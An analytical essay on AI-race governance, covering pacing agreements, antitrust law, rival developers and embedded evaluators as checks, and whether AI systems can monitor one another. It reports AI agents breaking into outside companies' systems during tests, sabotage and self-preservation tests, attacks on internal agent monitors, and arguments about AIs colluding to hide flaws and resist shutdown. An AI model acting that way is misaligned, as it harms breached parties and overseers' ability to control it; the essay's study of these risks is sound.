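Rivals find it harder to hold back when they can hide what they have built. Suppose each firm learns of its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some months after building it. One firm can then race in secret, and by the time the other notices and starts racing too, the first has a lasting lead. The table gives the results for the same example.

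| Yearly danger | Outcome if each firm sees the other's progress | Longest delay in discovery that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing | None |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | About 8 months |
| 10% | Racing or pacing | About 3 years and 4 months |
| 25% | Pacing | Any length |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. But with any delay in discovering a rival's progress, mutual racing is an equilibrium however great the danger, even at levels that would otherwise rule it out. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through outside evaluators working inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities made a race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other.

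An agreement can also come too late. In the example with a danger of 6% a year, two firms that are level will pause for up to about eleven months to let safety catch up. If catching up would take longer, they keep racing, because they would lose growth during a pause while their existing models remained dangerous. The most profitable arrangement is also not always the safest. Under some conditions, which this example meets, the firms can earn more by taking turns developing at a dangerous speed than by pacing.

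Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by keeping to it. In the example, if safety advanced at 80% of full speed, firms could sustain pacing whenever the danger exceeded 2% a year. But the model has only two firms, and both know exactly where the safety limit is. Real developers would first have to agree on that limit, and a third developer could ignore it.

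### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei (2026) proposed such a slowdown on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, which he attributed to AI's growing role in building its successors. Second, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of AIs might do. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two months before his proposal, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

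He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models are different, in his view, and an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing would let training continue, but developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

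His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

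Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all agreed with him, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). None of them had to slow down to endorse the essay. But their support matters in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where each firm's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported three days after the essay that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. American politicians who want to win the race with China have an obvious reason to oppose a slowdown. In July, Republican senator Jim Banks said, "The AI race is one that America can't afford to lose," when he introduced a bill to help AI companies defend themselves together against foreign adversaries.

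The objection has some force. China's Moonshot is only about three months behind the leaders, so if American developers stood still for that long and Moonshot kept up its pace, it could draw level with what they now sell. Amodei partly shares this worry. He opposes letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first and wants to keep American export controls. In his November essay, he also praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could shorten the time that a dangerous development stays hidden, though it would not slow anyone down.

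### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model.

The companies promised four layers of safety controls and audits, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists as internal controls, internal audits, external audits, and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) notes that the accord leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

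Gan expects that the accord won't slow development, because it doesn't limit how much computing power developers put into building stronger models. Developers still gain as much from speeding up as they did before signing. The audits could still make the race less dangerous if they led developers to do more safety work. In Gan's model, requiring every developer to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe in a race from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on research lowers it to 4%. These figures depend on the assumptions behind his 75%, but under those assumptions speed affects the risk far more than the share of computing power devoted to safety.

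Supporters defend the accord on other grounds. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any later promise to slow down, and wrote that the accord included a call for similar steps across the industry. On this view, the accord doesn't limit speed but prepares for a limit.

Critics doubt that inspection achieves much without punishment. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks heed their supervisors only because the government can impose serious penalties. Fudenberg and Koh's model offers a partial answer, because in it the penalty for cheating comes from the rival, which starts racing as soon as it finds out. Evaluators with no power to fine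 anyone could support that kind of restraint if they quickly told other developers about unreleased models. An audit that goes only to the company's own board would not help, and rivals would not punish a developer for neglecting a danger if the neglect gave it no lead over them.

### What American antitrust law allows

Developers that want to go further than the accord have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without hearing any justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

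Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains how antitrust law applies to cooperation between AI developers. Developers could test one another's models, report incidents or share methods, and he thinks most such cooperation might survive an antitrust challenge. An agreement to pause together might be the most useful kind, but it is also the most vulnerable to a challenge, because a court could easily see it as a restriction on output, which is a classic antitrust offence.

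Even lawful cooperation can look too risky to a cautious company. Felstead suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 joint exercise to testing models that each had already released. In December 2024, the antitrust agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described arrangements unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. It guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss rather than the usual triple. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it probably doesn't protect a joint pause. Felstead proposes allowing such restrictions if developers can show that they reduce a specific risk, under a process that is open, limited in time and subject to review.

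Courts may not accept safety as a defence for an agreement between rivals to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept a defence that amounted to saying competition itself was harmful. Developers who argue that competition makes AI unsafe would be making much the same claim.

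A company that slows down on its own has made no agreement, so the Sherman Act's ban on agreements does not apply. Felstead makes this distinction in discussing OpenAI's charter, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-minded project that gets close to AGI. A promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, but the other project would have to accept OpenAI's help, which could make the arrangement an agreement. The restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model is more likely to be lawful, because each firm watches its rival and decides for itself. A court might still infer an agreement if the firms had discussed their plans.

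### The proposed exemption

Banks and the Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) describes a "narrowly tailored" exemption that would let AI companies share information about threats and coordinate their defences against certain national security risks. Rules against price fixing and monopoly would stay in force. The exemption would help developers warn one another about a stolen model or a new method of attack, but it probably would not allow them to slow down together.

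A broader House proposal, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would also exempt companies that coordinate delays exclusively to reduce AI security risks. This is much closer to what Amodei wants, but a cartel would also want the exemption if it could claim the same purpose.

No antitrust exemption seems to have become law by late 2026. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but a provision in a draft bill has no legal force. AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", a business term for building an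 advantage that keeps competitors out.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a politically varied group of antitrust specialists about an exemption. Most of them opposed a formal exemption too, but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to industries' long history of using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and preferred direct regulation.

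The agencies could give guidance without new legislation. A company can describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a "business review", a statement of how the department would apply the law to the plan. Developers could use this to find out whether the government would sue over a particular pause with a stated trigger and end date. If Congress set a limit on speed, developers would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement, which would avoid most of the legal difficulty. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation along these lines. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development.

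### Who gains from a slowdown

The administration's charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public, and critics of very different kinds also make it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Trent thinks that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz as warning that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it down.

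Rules can favour large developers even if nobody intends them to. If audits cost $50 million a year, they take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Open-weight developers cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded or monitor how those people use it, so a rule that required either would in effect ban open-weight models. A limit on the rate of progress could also preserve the lead of whichever developer was ahead when the limit began.

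The reply is that developers caught in a race gain from common rules even if the rules keep nobody out. In the two-developer contest, a rule that halved both developers' speed left each better off, and there was no third company to exclude. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, racing firms also have a reason to want regulation. A developer's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is a sham. Musk's support is also evidence against the idea that pacing is only a way to keep Anthropic ahead, though it does not rule out that all the large developers would gain at the expense of small ones.

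The details of a rule are better evidence of whether it protects the leading developers than the motives of the people who propose it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader holds back while the other firm develops at full speed, and both hold back only once they are level, so pacing does not protect the leader's position. A rule modelled on this would bind only developers whose models had reached a stated level of danger, and smaller developers could advance freely until theirs did. If the leading developers supported a rule that let their competitors catch up, it would be much harder to argue that they were trying to shut them out.

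## Rival developers as watchdogs

A promise to slow down, or any other safety promise, is worth little unless someone can tell when a developer breaks it. Rivals seem well placed to do this because they employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. That is partly why some people fear that a single project would leave no outside experts able to expose it. Rivals may also win the customers that an exposed developer loses.

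For rivals to restrain one another in this way, four things have to be true:

1. A rival has the skill and the access to find the fault.
2. It gains by publishing what it finds.
3. Customers, journalists or officials believe it.
4. It does not fear the same exposure.

A short sum shows how the second and fourth premises interact. Suppose a developer that exposes a rival's fault gains g in new business if its own model is sound. With probability q, its own model has the same fault, someone finds it, and the developer loses L. Publishing pays when

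(1 − q) × g > q × L.

Suppose exposure costs any developer $100 million of business. If there are only two developers, the accuser gains everything its rival loses, so publishing pays if q is below 50%. If there are five, the other four share the $100 million, so the accuser gains only $25 million and publishing pays only if q is below 20%. With more rivals, there are more possible accusers, but each has less to gain by speaking up.

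### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The closest developers have come to inspecting one another was an exercise in early summer 2025. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Both companies tested these public models through the developer API, with some safety filters relaxed, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*.

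The simulated scenarios covered misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI cautioned that the tests checked for bad tendencies and were not full threat analyses.

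So a rival did help publish unflattering results, and its tests covered sycophancy, which OpenAI had failed to test that spring. But the companies were cooperating, since both agreed to the exercise and published at the same time. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it described as substantially better on sycophancy and misuse, so the exposure probably did it little harm.

The two companies do not seem to have repeated the exercise in public. In the closest later equivalent, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This included the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. A developer would be very unwise to show that reasoning to a competitor, who could learn from it how to build a better model.

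### Criticism of xAI in July 2025

In July 2025 xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks on X. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI released Grok 4 that month without a system card, the safety report that developers normally publish with a new model. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic objected publicly. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but said "it's not about competition".

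Barak evidently worried about the third premise, that people would take his criticism for marketing. It helped him that anyone could check the charge by looking for the system card. He also had little to fear from the same accusation, since OpenAI published such reports. But outsiders could not tell whether xAI had tested Grok 4 without publishing the results or had not tested it at all.

xAI apologised for Grok's posts within days and published a model card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the release. The critics may have hastened it. But journalists had noticed the gap too, and at the end of July xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI models, which asks for documentation of this kind.

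The improvement was limited. Less than six months later, Grok was undressing strangers in photos at users' request. Axios reported that xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in the AI Safety Index of July 2026. Rivals' employees had shamed xAI into publishing a document, which is much easier than changing how it builds its products.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

A year later, four developers admitted that their models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models became public in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed its first incidents on 30 July, and Meta followed on 5 August. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies, and Google confirmed that its models had entered outside systems.

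OpenAI's agent got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas configuration errors had connected Anthropic's and Meta's models to it, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta said that Irregular, a firm that runs security tests for it, had made the error involving its model. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta's model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the internal environment of the company it breached.

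Nothing public shows that one company's report led to another's, although it may have. After OpenAI's incident, every other developer had a reason to search its own records, and admitting an incident is easier once a competitor has done so. Meta took advantage of this by describing its model's behaviour as similar to "previously reported instances with other companies". But ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the breach, so Meta may have been answering a journalist. The models had also become good at hacking at about the same time, which would produce a cluster of incidents even if no company influenced another. Knowing when each developer discovered its own incident would help to settle whether the reports were connected.

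The record suggests that no developer discovered a rival's break-in. Accusing a rival also carried an obvious risk. If Anthropic had criticised OpenAI for carelessness in mid-July, it would have had to report the same kind of failure itself by the end of the month.

### What rivals cannot see

A competitor can buy access to a finished model like any other customer, but many dangers arise before the model is finished. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much also depends on the company's procedures,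 such as whether its monitoring covers every place where its agents work.

Only someone the company lets in can check its internal monitoring. One of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and later an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Neither company would have given a competitor such detailed knowledge of its defences.

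Rivals also have good reason to keep quiet about faults they share. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the strongest developers lacked independent oversight and credible long-term plans for managing risk. A developer that campaigned on this would invite questions about itself, and perhaps a law that bound it too. Rivals are therefore better at exposing a company that falls below the industry's usual practice, as xAI did, than at exposing faults in that practice, which requires somebody who doesn't sell AI models.

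### Evaluators inside the developers

Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have been giving independent evaluators inside access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

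A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contractor's than an inspector's.

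The terms vary a good deal. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's terms appear in its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access like an employee's | In the reports of November 2026, any non-public information |
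| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, though not merely because it is unfavourable; what employees say, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |

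All three may tell readers when such restrictions have affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

### Did competition bring the evaluators in?

Competition probably helped to produce the promises, as it should in a race to the top. On 12 September, Amodei's essay committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and within hours Altman pledged them for OpenAI. Mowshowitz describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's.

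Mowshowitz argues that the access terms OpenAI gave evaluators fall short of Altman's pledge, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. A company that wants to match a rival's reputation can start by making a similar announcement, and customers are unlikely to read the access terms.

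The origins of Anthropic's arrangement also predate Amodei's essay. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) records that METR's staff had begun a study inside the company on 12 August, a month earlier. The summer's break-ins had given every developer a reason to seek outside reassurance, regardless of competition.

### What the first reports could say

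That study is the best test so far of what embedded evaluators can achieve. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

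METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. No rival could have published that judgment, because it rested on a private version of the risk report and other internal data.

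However, readers have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers" (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to give it the full report. In its reply of 4 December, the company conceded that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026).

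In this case, competition weakens the check. A developer with no rivals would have one less excuse for withholding the evidence, although it might still fear thieves and hostile governments. The published estimate also shows OpenAI and Google that Anthropic has sped up, which could make them hurry too.

### Who decides what the evaluators examine

Critics object that the developers choose their inspectors and decide what the inspectors may look at. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the industry, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

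The complaint about staff may weaken, since METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic itself wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were not yet standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, or a settled way to fund them. Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the practice "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions.

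Developers also choose who evaluates them, much like companies that pay for their own credit ratings. METR and Transluce take no fee for this work, but they need access, and a developer may not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it. If several evaluators compete for access to a few developers, the most accommodating may do best, as the lenient garages did in New York. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is evidence against this concern, but it is only one report.

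Narrow terms can exclude the most important findings even when the evaluator is honest. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. If Transluce had been inside OpenAI under its present agreement and had seen a model used only within the company carry out such an attack, it could have told OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it could not have published the finding.

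## Whether AI systems can hold one another in check

Outside evaluators are few, and they see only what a developer shows them. AI systems could do much more of the checking, because they can read far more of one another's work than people can. But a system that checks others must meet Madison's two conditions. It must be independent, so that it doesn't share their faults, and it must have a motive to expose those faults.

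### Drexler's case for many untrusted systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people could get trustworthy results from AI systems they don't trust by giving the systems different and opposed jobs. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which restates an argument from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he divides a large task into parts. Some systems compete to propose plans and to criticise them. People choose a plan, with advice from systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, and other systems monitor the work and report to people.

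AI systems cannot hold one another in check if they collude, for example if the systems reviewing a proposal hide a flaw that the system proposing it built in. Drexler argues that their ability to collude depends on conditions that a developer can largely control.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
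| It can survive some defectors | One defector ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| Any two systems can communicate | Information passes only through limited channels |
| They deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
| They all know that these circumstances hold | They lack that knowledge |

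In his view, good engineering already favours the conditions on the right. A developer that wants reliable answers will ask several different systems and add critics, any one of which could stop a plot. It will also tend to use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier questions.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute him. Applying his claim is harder, because a developer has to know that its own arrangement works. Copies of a single model are an obvious difficulty. They may not need messages to coordinate, since each can expect the others to decide as it does. Drexler accepts that, for some purposes, people should treat several copies as a single source of information.

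### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, thinks that using AI systems to check one another would fail if the systems were very capable. If twenty systems far cleverer than people could all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he considers it rash to expect betrayal. Two AIs with quite different goals would both lose if people switched them off, so both may prefer to remove that threat and divide what they gain. Only systems with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from cooperating.

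He expects such systems to cooperate with one another but not with people, because the systems could predict one another's reasoning and people could not predict it well enough to join the agreement. If people could predict an AI's reasoning that well, they could make a deal with one AI, or build one that they knew would cooperate, and would not need an elaborate system of checks.

A small sum shows how much depends on prediction. Suppose twenty systems could seize something worth 1 in total and share it equally, but only if all twenty keep quiet. A system that reports the plot gets a reward worth 0.01 from the people in charge. If each of the other nineteen keeps quiet with probability p, independently of the rest, then keeping quiet is worth

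p¹⁹ ÷ 20.

If p is 90%, this comes to 0.007, and a system does better by reporting. If p is 99%, it comes to 0.041, and a system does better by keeping quiet. The threshold is about 92%. Drexler's conditions mostly keep p low by making the systems unlike one another and limiting what each can learn about the rest. Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to work out enough about one another to bring p close to 1.

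Drexler replied that this argument doesn't apply to his proposal, and that dismissing such a promising approach would require something close to a mathematical proof. He objects to treating intelligence as a kind of creature, because a language model trained to predict text can do difficult work, and even simulate a scheming character, without having lasting goals of its own. A system whose only goal is to answer the current question has no reason to seek a twentieth of the prize.

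Yudkowsky and Drexler therefore disagree about whether any system capable enough to do this work would also have lasting goals and be able to predict the other systems. They disagree less about weaker AI. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubts that they could protect the world before somebody built stronger ones. Drexler thinks they could, by designing defences and testing them in simulated attacks. Yudkowsky also thinks that building one AI to work on a single engineering problem, without ever thinking about minds, would be very dangerous, but less dangerous than building AIs to detect one another's deceptions, because those AIs would have to think about deception all the time.

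A system of checks requires AI models that are independent enough of one another and have sufficiently opposed motives. Experiments can show whether existing models meet these requirements, but they cannot settle how superintelligent models would behave.

### A deliberately diverse population

A group led from King's College London goes further than Drexler and recommends diversity among AI systems because it believes nobody can guarantee that a powerful AI is aligned. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) proposes a population of systems with different goals and ways of reasoning, which would restrain one another without a central controller.

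Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that misalignment is inevitable and that nobody can fully control a sufficiently general AI. Their mathematical argument starts from Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. An AI agent could simulate another program and settle on a fixed answer only if that program finishes. Anyone who could always predict whether an agent will settle could therefore predict whether any program will finish, which Turing showed to be impossible.

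The proof doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it rules out only a single method that works for every possible agent. People can still prove things about a particular agent, just as they can prove that many particular programs finish. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) also argues that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But it points out that developers could build provably aligned systems out of provably aligned parts and require an AI to stop after a limited number of steps. These proposals are far from a method for today's language models, but they show that guarantees are possible despite undecidability. The proof also gives no reason to prefer many systems to one, because a population of AIs is no easier to predict than a single AI.

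*Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* supports having many agents by claiming that, if they are independent and have unrelated objectives, the probability that all of them behave harmfully falls exponentially as their number grows. With five agents that each have a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all five do is 0.001%. But the chance that at least one does is 41%, up from 10% with a single agent. More agents therefore make people safer only if the harmless ones can stop a harmful one in time. The exponential fall also depends on the agents being independent, which the supplement assumes.

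To test the idea, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues staged ten debates on ethical questions and analysed 1,029 comments. In one version, a human expert tried to provoke commercial models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the other, two open models told to be contrary or extreme tried to sway other open models. The commercial models seldom changed their opinions. The open models often did, and they expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers interpret as resilience. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) adds that rigidity makes the commercial models harder to correct if they have already gone wrong.

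A model that a contrarian can persuade is easier to correct but also easier to corrupt. The debates are weak evidence for the proposal because they measured changes of opinion, not whether one system stopped another from doing harm. The comparison is also uneven, because the provocateur was a person in one version and AI models in the other. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves warn that divergence among open models "risks misalignment if it is not controlled".

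### What independence is worth

AI systems that should check one another can fail together through a shared flaw, copying or deliberate collusion. Systems with a shared flaw make the same mistake independently. In copying, one system misbehaves after seeing another do it. In deliberate collusion, each system avoids competing with the others or exposing them because it expects to gain if they do the same. Isolating the systems from one another prevents copying and makes collusion much harder, but it doesn't stop systems with a shared flaw from making the same mistake.

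A shared flaw can undo much of the benefit of adding reviewers. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of faults. Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. All three then miss the 10% of faults in the blind spot. Each reviewer independently misses a ninth of the other 90%, so all three miss another 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.1%. In total, about 10% of faults get past all three.

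| Reviewers | Faults that all miss, if independent | Faults that all miss, if half of each one's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

With the blind spot, the second reviewer is well worth having and the next eight achieve almost nothing.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies share far more mistakes than independent reviewers would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. People presumably also choose some wrong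 answers more often than others, so not all of this overlap comes from the way companies build AI.

Kim and colleagues also found that models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were of similar size. But having the same developer added only 2 percentage points to the overlap on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models had more errors in common even when their developers and architectures differed. This weakens the case that progress will make AI systems better at checking one another, because the models best able to do so may also be the most likely to miss the same things.

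When Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put together a panel of nine models from seven families, it was worth only about two independent judges. The calculation uses the average correlation φ between the judges' errors. A panel of k judges is worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and φ = 0.39, that is 2.2, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth less than 2.6. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would have produced fewer than one such case. About half of those shared mistakes were judgments that two sentences contradicted each other when most people thought they did not.

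The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Forecasting avoids this problem because forecasts can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters.

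Comparing models two at a time can still understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Chen had predicted 2.3% from the overlap between pairs of models. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a few of them might have faulty answer keys, but a similar pattern appeared in programming, where all the models failed on 7.9% of tasks.

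A developer might hope to solve this by choosing a checker from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the idea on 15 open-weight models from five families. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

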